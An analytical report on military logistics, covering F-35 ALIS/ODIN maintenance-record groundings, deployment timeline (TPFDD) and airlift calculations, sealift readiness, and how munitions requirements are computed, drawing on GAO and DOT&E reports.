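An Army driver can take out a truck whose mileage record is wrong, but policy allows an F-35 to fly only when the fleet's logistics software holds a complete set of electronic records for the jet's installed parts. The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Its logistics software is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which the Pentagon has been replacing since 2020 with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN).

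### How data travels from the jet to Lockheed Martin

During a flight, the jet saves maintenance data, including fault codes, on a portable memory device called the "brick". After landing, the ground crew copies the data to the squadron's server, the Standard Operating Unit. That server exchanges data with a national server, the Central Point of Entry, which normally serves a country's entire F-35 fleet. The national servers connect to a central computer, the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit. GAO reported in 2020 that Lockheed Martin owned the world's only such computer and that all F-35 data went through it.

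Mechanics use desktop computers and rugged laptops to look up instructions and record repairs. According to DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office, the squadron's server also helps diagnose faults, tracks the remaining life of critical components, and uses recorded damage to work out how stealthy the jet still is. The applications work fully only when the server can exchange data with the national and central levels.

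ALIS combined more than 65 applications for maintenance, supply, training and mission planning in one system, whereas older aircraft used several simpler ones. This was meant to give fleet managers the same view of every jet and part, and to let squadrons work in the field with fewer people and less equipment. But the Pentagon set only broad requirements and left Lockheed Martin to lead the development. The version needed to finish the jet's development testing came out in 2018, eight years late.

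### Why a missing record can ground a sound jet

Some F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining flying hours. A jet is "electronically complete" when ALIS holds the record of every such part installed on it. Requiring complete records has a safety purpose, because a mechanic can see that a part fits properly but not how many hours it has flown on another jet.

If a mechanic correctly installs a sound spare part but the part's record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the squadron should ground the jet. To clear the signal, the squadron has to find or correct the record, often by sending Lockheed Martin an "action request". Users told GAO that they sometimes waited months for a reply and could not search other squadrons' requests for an existing solution.

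One bad record is enough to make a jet incomplete, so even a very low error rate can affect many aircraft. In a hypothetical fleet where each jet had 500 tracked parts and 99.9 per cent of records were correct, the chance that all of a jet's records were correct would be 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. Nearly four jets in ten would have at least one bad record. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster, since one bad delivery can affect several jets.

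### What GAO found in 2020

GAO's auditors visited five of the ten American F-35 locations and heard from more than 160 pilots, mechanics, supply staff and contractors. They also sent questions to the other five. This is good evidence of problems at those bases in 2018 and 2019, but it does not measure the whole fleet, and it is more than six years old.

Users at all five locations said that records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. At one location, users had between 0 and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts (81 per cent) delivered to one location in June 2018 came without electronic records.

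Because mechanics did not trust ALIS, they kept their own spreadsheets of inspection deadlines and aircraft performance. Users at one location estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five full-time people. Users also feared that somebody would overlook a critical item while copying data by hand. One Air Force location had assigned 20 people full time to deal with ALIS problems, although the programme had expected the system to reduce the number of people squadrons needed.

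Users at all five locations said that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years, and users at four said they could produce reports they previously could not.

A few locations had counted the hours that jets spent on the ground because of ALIS, and their figures differ widely.

| What a location counted | Period | Hours grounded | Share of possible flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets waiting for answers to ALIS-related requests | October 2018 to September 2019 | 9,262 | 9% |
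| Jets grounded as a direct result of ALIS problems | October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 | 2% |
| Jets unable to fly because of ALIS-related problems | Fiscal year 2018 | 3,246 | 0.5% |

The 9 per cent figure probably covers far fewer jets than the other two. If "possible flight hours" means every hour of the year, 9,262 hours is 9 per cent of the total for about 12 jets, while the other two figures imply several dozen jets each. One squadron's very bad year can have little effect on a large base's overall figure.

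The difference could decide whether a planner keeps a mission. The squadron in the earlier example had 24 jets, each available with probability 0.65, and a 91 per cent chance of having the 13 it needed. If ALIS took two percentage points off availability, that chance would fall to 87 per cent, and the mission would still meet a rule requiring an 80 per cent chance. If it took off nine points, the chance would fall to 65 per cent, and the staff would drop the mission.

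The F-35 fleet's mission capable rate in fiscal year 2019 was 59.5 per cent, against a minimum target of 75. Recovering the two percentage points lost to ALIS groundings would have closed only a small part of that gap. GAO warned, however, that the programme recorded ALIS groundings as supply or maintenance problems, so their effect across the fleet was unknown.

### Squadron leaders who flew the jets anyway

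Squadrons sometimes flew jets that the software signalled should be grounded. Users at all five locations told GAO that squadron leaders could decide to fly a jet with missing or wrong records, although the practice varied by location and type of part. At one location it was common to fly jets with more than 20 such records. The two locations that reported groundings of 2 and 0.5 per cent said their figures did not capture every effect of ALIS, partly because commanders sometimes flew the jets anyway.

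One commander generally required his mechanics to resolve data problems before a jet flew, but said that in a war his squadron would carry out its missions with missing or inaccurate ALIS data and accept the risk. A planner who applied the squadron's peacetime availability to a war plan would therefore undercount its jets. In a squadron of 24, the undercount would be about half a jet if ALIS grounded 2 per cent of the aircraft, and about two jets if it grounded 9 per cent. Other commanders might decide differently, so a headquarters would have to ask each of them before counting on the extra aircraft.

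The willingness to override ALIS is a strong argument against treating it as an automatic veto, but it also weakens the warning when a fault is real. Suppose a squadron gets 200 record alerts a week, and one of them correctly identifies an unsafe part. Checking each alert for 15 minutes would take 50 hours. An officer who dismissed them all would be right 199 times out of 200 and would feel that this was sound judgement, but would let a jet with an unsafe part fly every week. Users told GAO they worried that squadrons used to ignoring false alerts might ignore a legitimate one.

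Squadrons could reduce the danger by sorting alerts according to what the missing record covers. A missing history for an engine part with a fixed life deserves more attention than one for a part that mechanics can inspect on the jet. Squadrons could also log every override and compare those jets' rate of in-flight faults with that of fully documented jets. The comparison would make overrides look somewhat safer than they are, but would be better than nothing. GAO did not report how the flights made after overrides turned out.

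### Faults that ALIS does not record

ALIS can also make the fleet look more reliable than it is. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight because the software becomes unstable, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the test office's assessment for fiscal year 2025. Pilots have underreported them after landing, so the jet's reliability figures do not accurately reflect the instability.

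DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* from the previous year explains how the gap persisted. Pilots could enter resets by hand, but the process was cumbersome, and the services' policy was to rely on ALIS to record them automatically, which ALIS could not do. Only proprietary tools used by Lockheed Martin's field engineers could identify the resets. DOT&E has recommended automatic logging in every annual report since fiscal year 2022.

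A hypothetical squadron illustrates how this could mislead a planner. It flies 500 hours in a month and records ten critical failures, or one every 50 hours. Its pilots also reset their systems 15 times, and counting those resets raises the rate to one problem every 20 hours. Four jets on a two-hour mission fly eight hours in total. If problems occur at random, the chance that none of the four has trouble is 85 per cent at the recorded rate, but 67 per cent when resets are included.

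These omissions do not cancel out the false groundings. A squadron with both problems would seem to have too few jets for a mission, while the jets it did have would seem more dependable in the air than they were.

### What ODIN is now

By the time GAO published its report in March 2020, the Pentagon had decided to replace ALIS with ODIN. GAO described three separate efforts to fix or redesign ALIS. The programme office was working out new requirements, an Air Force team was writing new applications with mechanics at one base, and Lockheed Martin was building its own version. ALIS then had about 8 million lines of code and 4,700 open defects. Lockheed Martin ranked about a fifth of the defects in the two most serious categories.

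Official sources still differ on whether ODIN is ALIS renamed or a replacement for it. On the status page for its 2020 recommendations, GAO states in one entry that ALIS "has been renamed" ODIN, and in another that the Pentagon plans to rename the system when it completes the upgrade. DOT&E calls ODIN the system replacing ALIS, and in its fiscal 2025 report it still advised the programme to correct security faults in ALIS before moving the ALIS software onto ODIN.

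ALIS and ODIN are easy to confuse because the hardware, the software and the name have been changing at different speeds. In February 2024 new ODIN servers were reaching squadrons, but they ran ALIS software and depended on the same squadron, national and central levels. The programme had first planned to move all the software in one step, but by late 2024 it had decided to repackage it a few features at a time, in releases every six months, while adding functions that users had long requested. It expected the first release in the summer of 2025 and the third in the summer of 2026. It was also still installing a final version of ALIS, which it expected to finish by November 2025.

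Mechanics in a squadron with an ODIN server may still use software that began as ALIS. Faster servers should help with the slow screens users complained about, but they cannot fill in a missing part record. DOT&E has asked the programme to test data integrity rigorously during the move to ODIN.

In 2020 the Pentagon could not measure how the F-35's logistics system affected the fleet. In April 2026 it gave GAO documents showing that it had set performance targets for ODIN and had a process for measuring the system's effect on the fleet, including on mission capable rates. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented but did not publish any of the measurements.

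### Why fewer jets are ready

According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the American fleet's mission capable rate fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, and its full mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 per cent. In the 24-jet squadron, assuming again that jets fail independently, the drop from 67 to 44 per cent would cut the chance of having at least 13 jets from 94 per cent to 21. A staff would then probably be right to drop the mission, because the shortage would be real and flying the jets with bad paperwork would not make up for it.

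The Joint Program Office, which runs the F-35 for the American services and their partners, examined the causes in 2024. It found too few spare parts, inefficient maintenance, suppliers and repair depots without enough capacity, several versions of the jet that each needed different parts, a rigid international structure, and corrosion. Air Force officials said the 2025 decline also came from new jets that the programme had accepted even though late software left them unable to perform missions.

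None of these explanations includes ALIS or ODIN. The "software delays" involved Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade to the jet's onboard computers, not the logistics system. But the old habit of recording ALIS groundings as supply or maintenance problems may have hidden some of the system's effect. The public evidence indicates that the logistics software caused some lost hours at some bases, but there appears to be no published way to determine how much of the 23-point fall it caused.

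The late software for the new jets cannot explain the fall alone either. The services had 41 jets with the new computers out of 695 at the end of fiscal year 2024, and 158 out of 812 a year later. If deliveries were steady, these jets averaged about 13 per cent of the fleet over that year. Even if none of them had counted as mission capable at any time that year, the older jets would have needed a rate of about 51 per cent to produce the overall 44, which is still well below 67.

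Programme officials told GAO that they had historically underestimated how many spares the full fleet would need, which contributed to the shortage of parts. Because the parts themselves were missing, a commander could not override the problem on the day, as they could with a missing record. The officials also said that maintainers had tended to reorder a part only once none were left, although they had data that could have told them when to order it.

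In June 2025 the office began a plan to raise the mission capable rate to 80 per cent and the full mission capable rate to 65 per cent by 2030. It estimated that the American services would need to spend about $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031, with more than half of that going to spare parts and repair materials. Officials expected the rates to fall before they improved, which might not happen until late 2026 or later. The plan does not address the government's limited access to technical data.

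### What the incentive fees rewarded

The Pentagon has paid Lockheed Martin fees for keeping the fleet ready, which required them to agree on how to measure readiness. From 2020 to 2023 it based the fees mainly on the full mission capable rate and on measures of supply. The supply fee depended partly on how many of the parts that need electronic records arrived ready to use. Parts that weren't ready had caused many of the groundings, so Lockheed Martin could earn more by fixing that problem.

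The targets were well below what the services needed, and Lockheed Martin could earn roughly half of the readiness fee by reaching the lowest threshold. Each quarter, the company and the programme office adjusted the measured rates for causes outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a service had postponed. In 19 of the 39 periods that GAO examined, the adjustment moved the full mission capable rate into a higher payment band. The office paid about $114 million of the $269 million available. GAO estimated that it would have paid about $60 million without the adjustments.

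There is a fair argument for the adjustments, because a company should not lose money when a service delays its own repairs, and GAO thought the reasons it reviewed appeared valid under the contract. But the adjusted figure was no use for planning. Suppose 35 of 100 jets are fully mission capable and a service's delays have grounded ten of the others. Leaving those ten out of the calculation raises the rate from 35 to 39 per cent, but the commander still has 35 jets. This example is invented and is not the contract's formula. Anyone using an F-35 rate from that period would need to know whether it was measured or adjusted.

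The office also kept poor records of the calculation. It gave GAO three different versions of the spreadsheet and did not document its switch from the formula in the contract. It made the switch because both sides agreed that the contract's formula inflated the company's performance, and the change lowered the payments by an estimated $3.7 million.

The contract for 2025 to 2028 pays Lockheed Martin for supplying parts instead. One measure it uses is the S-rate, the share of jets that cannot perform all their missions because parts are missing. The company can earn fees when the rate is between 24 and 38 per cent, although the programme's goal is 15 per cent. Officials said that the company controls supply more directly than readiness and had a lot of leverage in the negotiations. They expect the rate to fall to 24 per cent by 2028 and 15 per cent before 2030. GAO objected that the contract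 no longer rewards good maintenance, although Lockheed Martin still does much of the maintenance planning.

### Who owns the data

Data rights are a government's contractual rights to see, use and share a supplier's technical data and software. In 2020 Pentagon officials told GAO that they had struggled to obtain the ALIS source code, which they would need to lead the system's development. A senior official told Congress in 2019 that because ALIS data flowed through the computers of the contractor, Lockheed Martin, it was unclear who owned the data. Lockheed Martin's representatives argued that, as the original developer, the company was in the best position to modernise the system.

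The same problem affects repairs. GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon determine which technical data it owned and which it needed, but the Pentagon has not fully done so. Officials said in 2023 that many projects to help mechanics repair jets had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. Maintainers told GAO in 2025 that they could not fix significant corrosion without contractors' help. The government could buy more rights, but companies have a legitimate interest in protecting designs they developed, and buying rights late is harder than including them in the first contract.

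Access to data also determines who can check an estimate. The government owns the F-35's spare parts until mechanics install them, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no records showing how many it had bought or where they all were. Through fiscal year 2025 the programme office counted only parts and equipment worth more than $1 million, and during 2026 its counts at individual sites relied on data from contractors. A forecast of spares needs to start with the number in stock, and for cheaper parts the government may have to rely on the supplier's count.

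### How long can the jet fly disconnected?

ALIS was cumbersome to deploy. The cases that hold a squadron's servers weigh about 200 pounds each, and on a ship they typically need their own room with special power and cooling. Squadrons sometimes left the servers at home and relied on an internet link, which could be slow or absent at forward bases. Users at all five locations that GAO visited had completed deployments with ALIS, but preparing took time, which made it harder to leave at short notice.

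GAO recommended in 2018 that the programme test the F-35 during long periods without ALIS. At the end of 2019 the Pentagon still had not determined how long the jet could safely fly without it. Testers ran a limited trial in August 2023 with a squadron's server offline, and another in July and August 2024 with the server cut off from the national one. DOT&E was still analysing the data when it wrote its fiscal 2024 report, and its next annual report gave no results, so there is no public figure for how many days or weeks the jet can safely fly without ALIS.

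A single figure might mislead, because the limit depends partly on the commander. Suppose a squadron without a link cannot correct any records, and each day 2 per cent of the jets with complete records develop a record problem. If all the records were complete at the start, 82 per cent of the jets would still have complete records after 10 days, and 55 per cent after 30. A commander who insists on complete records would lose the use of almost half the squadron's jets in a month. One who overrides the system would lose none to record problems, but would still run out of parts and would know less each day about how much life the installed ones had left. The 2 per cent rate is invented, but a test could measure the real one.

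Later versions should help. The ODIN servers are smaller and faster, and DOT&E reported plans for an early 2026 release that would work better offline. Reliance on contractors is harder to fix. Some squadrons needed contractors on deployments to keep ALIS running, and users told GAO that this could cause difficulties in combat. In 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon check whether mechanics on deployment have the authority and technical data to repair jets themselves. The Pentagon does not expect to finish that work until 2029.

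### What allies depend on

Seven partner countries helped develop the F-35, and by March 2026 twelve more had joined as customers. They share a pool of spare parts, a supply chain and, according to GAO's 2020 description, Lockheed Martin's central computer. A later version of ALIS let partners manage their own data separately but kept the central computer. When the Pentagon consulted partners about redesigning the system, representatives of some countries said strict security rules would probably prevent their governments from accepting a cloud-hosted version.

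This evidence does not support rumours that the United States could switch off another country's F-35s remotely. GAO's 2020 and 2026 reports and DOT&E's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 describe no such switch, but they cannot rule one out because parts of the F-35's testing are classified. Even without a switch, a government could make an ally's jets harder to use by withholding spare parts, software updates or technical help. Washington suspended Turkey from the programme in 2019, so partners know that access can end for political reasons.

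An ally that lost American support would probably feel the effects gradually. Jets that worked the day before would presumably still fly the next morning, but fewer would be available as parts wore out and problems with their records went unresolved. The speed of the decline would depend on the ally's own stocks and on how much risk its commanders would accept. An allied staff planning an operation that Washington might oppose has to treat American support as an assumption in its feasibility test. Without a tested figure for how long the jets can fly disconnected, it cannot say how many weeks the plan would survive if that support were withdrawn.

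## How is a deployment timeline computed, and which plans can it rule out?

American planners work out when units and cargo will arrive by comparing the TPFDD, the list of what must be moved, with the available aircraft, ships and ports. These dates matter because a squadron of working jets is of little use to a commander if its mechanics and bombs arrive three weeks late.

### What the list contains and how planners test it

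The entry *time-phased force and deployment data, time-phased force deployment data* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, gives an older American definition. Under it, a TPFDD also covers units already in place. It includes estimates of the cargo and people that belong to no unit, such as ammunition and replacement soldiers, and of the transport the whole movement will need.

Each entry on the list has dates. For the fuel battalion in the earlier examples, the list might show the 60 tankers ready to load on day 5 and due at a port in the theatre between days 28 and 32. The drivers would fly, so they would have their own entry. If their aircraft came late, the tankers would sit on the quay.

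To test the plan, software assigns each load to an aircraft or ship that is free once the load is ready. It then calculates when each unit's last load will arrive, which planners call closure. The movement is feasible if every unit closes by its latest arrival date. The U.S. Army's *Planning for Strategic Movement Control*, a training text, describes how planners used the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES) to match forces and supplies to transport in this way. When units close late, planners can reorder the list, move cargo from ships to aircraft, ask for more transport, drop units or accept a later start.

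People set the latest arrival dates and can make them unreasonably early. According to RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness*, the military required its cargo ships to arrive sooner than the rest of the delivery system could support. For example, if trains bring a ship's tanks on day 12, having the ship ready on day 5 doesn't get the tanks delivered any sooner.

### The airlift formula

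Planners often measure an air transport fleet in million ton-miles a day. One ton-mile is one short ton (907 kilograms) carried one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Mobility Planning Factors* (2018), a pamphlet for early estimates, gives this formula:

Ton-miles a day = aircraft × flying hours a day × speed × payload × productivity factor

The flying hours are an average for the whole fleet, so aircraft under repair lower the figure. The productivity factor is the share of each round trip that an aircraft spends carrying cargo towards the theatre. It is below one half because aircraft usually return empty and must also fly from their home base to collect the load.

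Suppose a fleet has 100 aircraft that fly 10 hours a day at 410 knots, each carrying 45 short tons, with a factor of 0.47:

100 × 10 × 410 × 45 × 0.47 = 8.67 million ton-miles a day

Moving 20,000 tons over 7,000 nautical miles takes 140 million ton-miles. This invented fleet needs about 16 days to do that if its aircraft fly an average of 10 hours a day, and 23 days if they average 7. A plan that needs the force in place by day 20 is therefore feasible only at the higher rate. At the lower rate, the staff could meet the deadline by leaving out about 2,700 tons, and the commander would then see a plan with a smaller force.

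A shortage of crews could cause that drop even if no aircraft broke down. The Air Force's formula for tanker crews uses a limit of 150 flying hours a month per crew. Under the same limit, 100 transports need 200 crews for each aircraft to fly 10 hours a day. With 140 crews, each can fly only 7.

| Change to the example | Days to deliver 20,000 tons |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 7 flying hours a day | 23 |
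| 12.5 hours, the Air Force's sustained rate for the C-17 transport | 13 |
| 14.5 hours, its short-term surge rate | 11 |
| 65 tons per aircraft | 11 |
| One airfield that unloads four aircraft at a time, day and night | 18 |
| The same airfield, open 16 hours a day | 27 |

The pamphlet lists 65 tons as the planning load for a C-17 but uses 45 in its worked example. Both can be reasonable, because bulky cargo fills an aircraft before it reaches its weight limit. A staff that used the higher figure would calculate that the force arrives five days sooner.

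Aircraft also cannot deliver cargo faster than the airfield can unload it. The fleet in the example can bring about 1,240 tons a day, but the pamphlet's table gives 1,130 tons for an airfield that unloads four C-17s at once, so adding aircraft would not speed up delivery. The table may be wrong, though, because its notes give a ground time of 2 hours 45 minutes per aircraft but its figures match 3 hours 15 minutes. At the shorter time, the airfield could take about 1,335 tons a day, which is more than the fleet brings.

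Another of the pamphlet's formulas underestimates how many aircraft a mission needs. To allow for breakdowns, it increases the number required by the percentage of the fleet that is not mission capable. If a plan needs 100 working aircraft and 70 per cent of the fleet is mission capable, the formula gives 130, of which only 91 would work. The correct number is 143. The error almost disappears when 90 per cent of the fleet is mission capable.

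The Air Force encourages planners to use detailed simulations for larger calculations and warns that the ton-mile figure generally overstates what a fleet can do in a particular operation.

### What the simulations add

GAO's *Defense Transportation* (2005) named nine models the Pentagon was then using to study its transport needs. They included the Model for Inter-theater Deployment by Air and Sea, the Air Mobility Operations Simulation, the Combined Mating and Ranging Planning System (which plans aerial refuelling), the Joint Throughput Modeling Tool and the Analysis of Mobility Platform. Planners have also used the Joint Flow and Analysis System for Transportation (JFAST) to test individual plans. A simulation can follow loads through a network of bases and ports, so it can show queues that do not appear in averages.

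Its results still depend on what planners enter. A C-17 crew needs at least 16.5 hours on the ground between duty periods, so aircraft keep moving on a long route only if fresh crews are waiting at the stops, as the Air Force's worked example assumes. Planners also have to assume that ships listed as ready can sail and that other countries will open their ports, and they have to choose a figure for how many ships and aircraft the enemy will destroy.

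### Saudi Arabia, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within a week American forces were on their way to defend Saudi Arabia. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had a draft plan for such a defence and had rehearsed it that July, but had no finished TPFDD. Planners built the list while aircraft were flying, and the tonnages and priorities kept changing. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander, moved combat units ahead of supply units because he feared an Iraqi attack, so even a finished list would have needed reordering.

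The *Antares*, one of the fast ships carrying a heavy division's equipment, broke down in the Atlantic. But Iraq did not invade Saudi Arabia while the force was assembling, and by January 1991 about half a million Americans were in the region. The deployment is good evidence that a large force can move without a finished schedule when it has five months, but much weaker evidence about a war in which the first weeks matter, because the paratroopers who arrived first would have struggled to stop Iraqi tanks.

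The Pentagon did not treat it as a clear success. Concern about transport after the war led to a major 1992 study of mobility requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Transportation* (2006). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Manual for Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data (TPFDD) Development and Deployment Execution* (1994) covers building the list during a crisis.

### Iraq, 2003

Planners had a prepared deployment schedule for the invasion of Iraq, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld set it aside. From late 2002 he reviewed and approved deployments in batches. He thought the schedule let the president choose only between sending everything and sending nothing, much as the railway timetable had limited the Kaiser in 1914, and that one enormous movement would undercut diplomacy. Approving batches also let the invasion begin with a much smaller force than older plans had required.

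Rumsfeld's defenders point out that the invasion began on 20 March 2003 and American troops took Baghdad on 9 April. A staff that insisted on the older plan's full force would have ruled out an attack on 20 March.

His critics, many of them Army officers and logisticians, say the batches separated units that needed each other. Truck, port and supply units came late, reservists had little notice, and the advancing divisions ran short of spare parts. The Army's own history of the campaign contains similar complaints. Critics also say the full schedule would have brought more troops to keep order after Baghdad fell.

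Both accounts can be true. The quick victory is strong evidence that the invasion did not need the older plan's full force. The shortages did not stop the advance, though they might have against a stronger army. The number of troops for the occupation was a separate decision, since Rumsfeld could have ordered a larger or smaller force using either method.

Neither method could have protected the plan from losing a port. Ships carrying the 4th Infantry Division's equipment waited off Turkey for permission to unload. Turkey's parliament refused on 1 March, and the division went through Kuwait instead, arriving too late for the battle for Baghdad.

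### The sealift exercise of 2019

In September 2019 US Transportation Command, the joint headquarters that moves American forces, activated 33 of the 61 government-owned cargo ships it keeps for war. Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) described the activation as the largest such test in the command's history. The command calculated a success rate of about 41 per cent and reported that less than half of the fleet would be fully ready to sail for a major operation.

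If 41 per cent of the 61 ships sailed on time, a planner would have 25. A plan that needed 30 shiploads in the first wave would fail, although it might pass if the staff could wait for repairs. Few plans could do without these ships, because the DoD Inspector General calculated that they provide 90 per cent of the cargo space that war plans require.

The inspector general also found in 2020 that planners had been working from unreliable reports. Military Sealift Command, which runs part of the fleet, relied on ships' captains to judge whether their ships could do the job. It had no procedure for comparing inspections with reports of broken equipment, or for reconciling those reports with the readiness system. As a result, Transportation Command's assessment of its ships was unreliable, and commanders could be wrong about when their first equipment and critical supplies would arrive.

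The 41 per cent is not a forecast of wartime performance either. RAND judged that such exercises do not accurately reflect the demands of a real deployment. Leaving port empty is easier than crossing an ocean fully loaded, as the *Antares* had to. But a captain in wartime might sail with a defect that counted as a failure in the exercise.

### The mobility studies and their assumptions

The Pentagon uses mobility studies to decide how many transport aircraft and ships it needs. These decisions limit commanders for decades, because their staffs can plan only with the fleet that exists.

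GAO's *DOD's Mobility Requirements* found that the results of the 1992 study depended on the assumed enemy threat and warning time. In the airlift example, the fleet needs 16 days to make the delivery, and the deadline is 20 days. If the president takes a week to decide, the aircraft have only 13 days and deliver about 16,100 tons. A staff that calls the plan infeasible is therefore also predicting how long the president will take to decide. GAO thought the study had understated American sealift, partly because it left out foreign and commercial container shipping. In this case, the error could rule out feasible plans.

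By the late 1990s the stated airlift requirement was 49.7 million ton-miles a day, with 29.2 million to come from Air Force aircraft and the rest from commercial carriers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Clamor for Airlift* reported that the Air Force could not meet it, mostly because spare parts were lacking and key systems were obsolete, particularly on the C-5, its largest transport. A study issued in 2001 also found a shortfall.

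The next study, in December 2005, concluded that the planned fleet was adequate, with acceptable risk. It dropped the ton-mile measure, which the Joint Staff considered inaccurate, and instead tested whether forces achieved combat tasks such as air superiority. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Mobility Metric Quandary* reported that some analysts suspected the Pentagon of rigging the result. Congress ordered a return to the ton-mile measure.

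The Joint Staff's objection was reasonable, because a fleet can meet a ton-mile target even if it delivers tents before air defences. But without any measure of transport, GAO could not tell how many aircraft and ships "adequate" meant. It recommended using both kinds of measure.

GAO's 2006 review also criticised what the study had modelled:

- The study used 2012 to represent the years 2007 to 2013, although 2012 had the fewest smaller operations, such as peacekeeping, of any year reviewed. Officials replied that 2012 was the most likely case and did not differ statistically from the others. In the airlift example, if smaller operations took 20 of the 100 aircraft, delivery would take just over 20 days and miss the deadline.
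- The study assumed that commanders would send many units early, to deter an enemy, but lacked the data to model how they would do so. In one scenario, these early movements made up about 60 per cent of the airlift before combat began.
- The study's report referred more than 80 times to the need for better models or data, without explaining how the gaps might change its conclusions.

Eight of the nine models had also not gone through the checks that Pentagon guidance required. Officials argued that decades of use were an equivalent test, but they could not give GAO documents to support this. Long use would be good evidence if someone had recorded the models' predictions and compared them with deployments such as those of 1990 and 2003. According to the status page for GAO (2005), officials still saw no need to check the older models when GAO closed one of its recommendations as not implemented.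 GAO's *Defense Transportation* (2010) found that the next study, which looked ahead to 2016, also needed more information to meet all its objectives.

### Crossing the Pacific under attack

American ships and aircraft reached the Gulf almost unopposed in 1990 and 2003, but planners cannot expect the same in a war with China. General Darren McDew (2018), then head of Transportation Command, told senators that US forces had taken their dominance for granted for 70 years and could no longer assume that supplies would arrive unchallenged. After wargames, the command had begun to include losses of its own ships and aircraft in its planning. McDew also warned that enemies might manipulate the command's data.

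Ship losses can leave a unit incomplete even when most of the total tonnage arrives. Suppose 60 ships cross the Pacific and the enemy sinks 5 per cent of them on each one-way crossing. Two deliveries would land about 108 shiploads instead of 120, a tenth less. But if an armoured brigade is spread over ten ships, the chance that all ten arrive on the first crossing is about 60 per cent. A staff that checks only tonnage might keep a plan that it would probably drop, or supplement with spare equipment, if it needed the whole brigade.

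Attacks on airfields could delay a deployment more than losses of aircraft. If missile damage to the airfield in the earlier example left room to unload only two aircraft at a time, delivering the 20,000 tons would take 35 days even if every transport survived.

The sealift fleet may also be too small. The Navy plans to renew it by extending the lives of old ships, buying used ones and building new ones. The DoD Inspector General (2025), which evaluated that work, notes that the Navy identified a near-term shortage of capacity before the new ships could enter service.

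General Randall Reed, McDew's third successor, told the Senate that commercial airlines and shipping companies provide the surge capacity that large operations need. An exercise cannot show how many civilian crews would sail towards missile fire, so a staff testing a Pacific plan has to assume a number.

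## How are munitions requirements calculated, and what did the war in Ukraine reveal about them?

A deployment that arrives on time still fails if its ships have too few missiles. The stock a staff can count on in a feasibility test depends on purchases made years earlier. To work out how much it should hold, the Pentagon calculates a munitions requirement, the number of each weapon its forces need for war plans, training and reserves.

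### From a war plan to a number of missiles

The Department of Defense's *DoD Munitions Requirements Process (MRP)* (2009), an instruction last amended in 2018, sets out a two-year cycle. Policy officials and the Joint Chiefs choose the scenarios and main assumptions. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates the enemy's forces and how quickly the enemy could repair damage from American weapons. Each regional commander then divides the enemy's targets among the services and allies for each phase of the war. Commanders may assign the same targets to more than one unit in case the enemy does something unexpected, which raises the total requirement.

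Each service calculates its combat requirement, the number of munitions it would need to destroy its share of enemy targets. It then adds munitions for forces that are not in the war, for current operations and patrols abroad, and for training and testing. The sum is the total munitions requirement.

The services calculate an unconstrained munitions requirement, which ignores existing stocks and budgets, and a second requirement limited to the stock they expect to have. Comparing the two shows commanders which targets they could not destroy with that stock. But the calculation does not oblige anyone to buy the missing weapons. Under the instruction, the services must balance the requirement against projected stocks and affordability when they write their budgets.

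The instruction also allows "reasonable production capacity" to limit the unconstrained requirement. If a war plan needs 5,000 missiles of one type but factories can make only 2,000, a service could enter 2,000 as the requirement, and the shortage would look smaller than it is.

GAO's *Defense Management* recommended that the Pentagon link regional commanders' needs directly to what the services buy, and the Pentagon reissued its instruction in 2003 in response. Eighmey (2026), in *Strengthening the Arsenal of Deterrence*, claims that the process still fails to guide budgets, but she cites a 2002 GAO report that predates the revision. She makes a stronger case in her newer criticism that the process leaves out what allies will need, although they buy from the same production lines. Congress has started to address this. The U.S. Code requires service chiefs to report their requirements to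 Congress each year, with separate figures for war plans against China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and a recent amendment adds estimated demand from allies.

### Why the length of the war matters so much

Suppose a scenario gives a service 300 targets for one type of missile in the first week. Nine in ten missiles launch properly, eight in ten of those get past the defences, and seven in ten of those that arrive destroy the target. Each missile therefore has a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, chance of success. If the service wants at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying each target, it has to fire four missiles at each one, because three give only 88 per cent. It therefore needs 1,200 missiles for that week.

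In each later week the enemy repairs 30 targets, which the service has to destroy again. The service also expects to lose 5 per cent of its missiles when ships are sunk and depots are bombed. It adds another 600 for other forces, current operations, training and testing.

| Assumed length of war | Targets to destroy | Missiles fired | Allowing for losses | Total requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
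| 4 weeks | 390 | 1,560 | 1,642 | 2,242 |
| 12 weeks | 630 | 2,520 | 2,653 | 3,253 |
| 26 weeks | 1,050 | 4,200 | 4,421 | 5,021 |

A service with 2,300 missiles has enough for the four-week war but less than half of what it needs for the 26-week one. New orders would not close the gap in time. The first delivery of a new missile order now takes 36 months or more, up from about 24, according to *Last Rounds?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

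The requirement also depends on whether crews can see if one missile has worked before firing the next. If they could, they would need an average of two missiles per target instead of four.

### What Ukraine's guns used

By January 2023 the United States had sent Ukraine more than a million 155-millimetre artillery shells, and CSIS thought the American stock was unlikely to recover within five years, according to 19FortyFive (2023). American factories made about 14,000 of these shells a month before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so a million was about six years of output. In March 2023 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said his army was using about 110,000 a month and needed more than three times as many.

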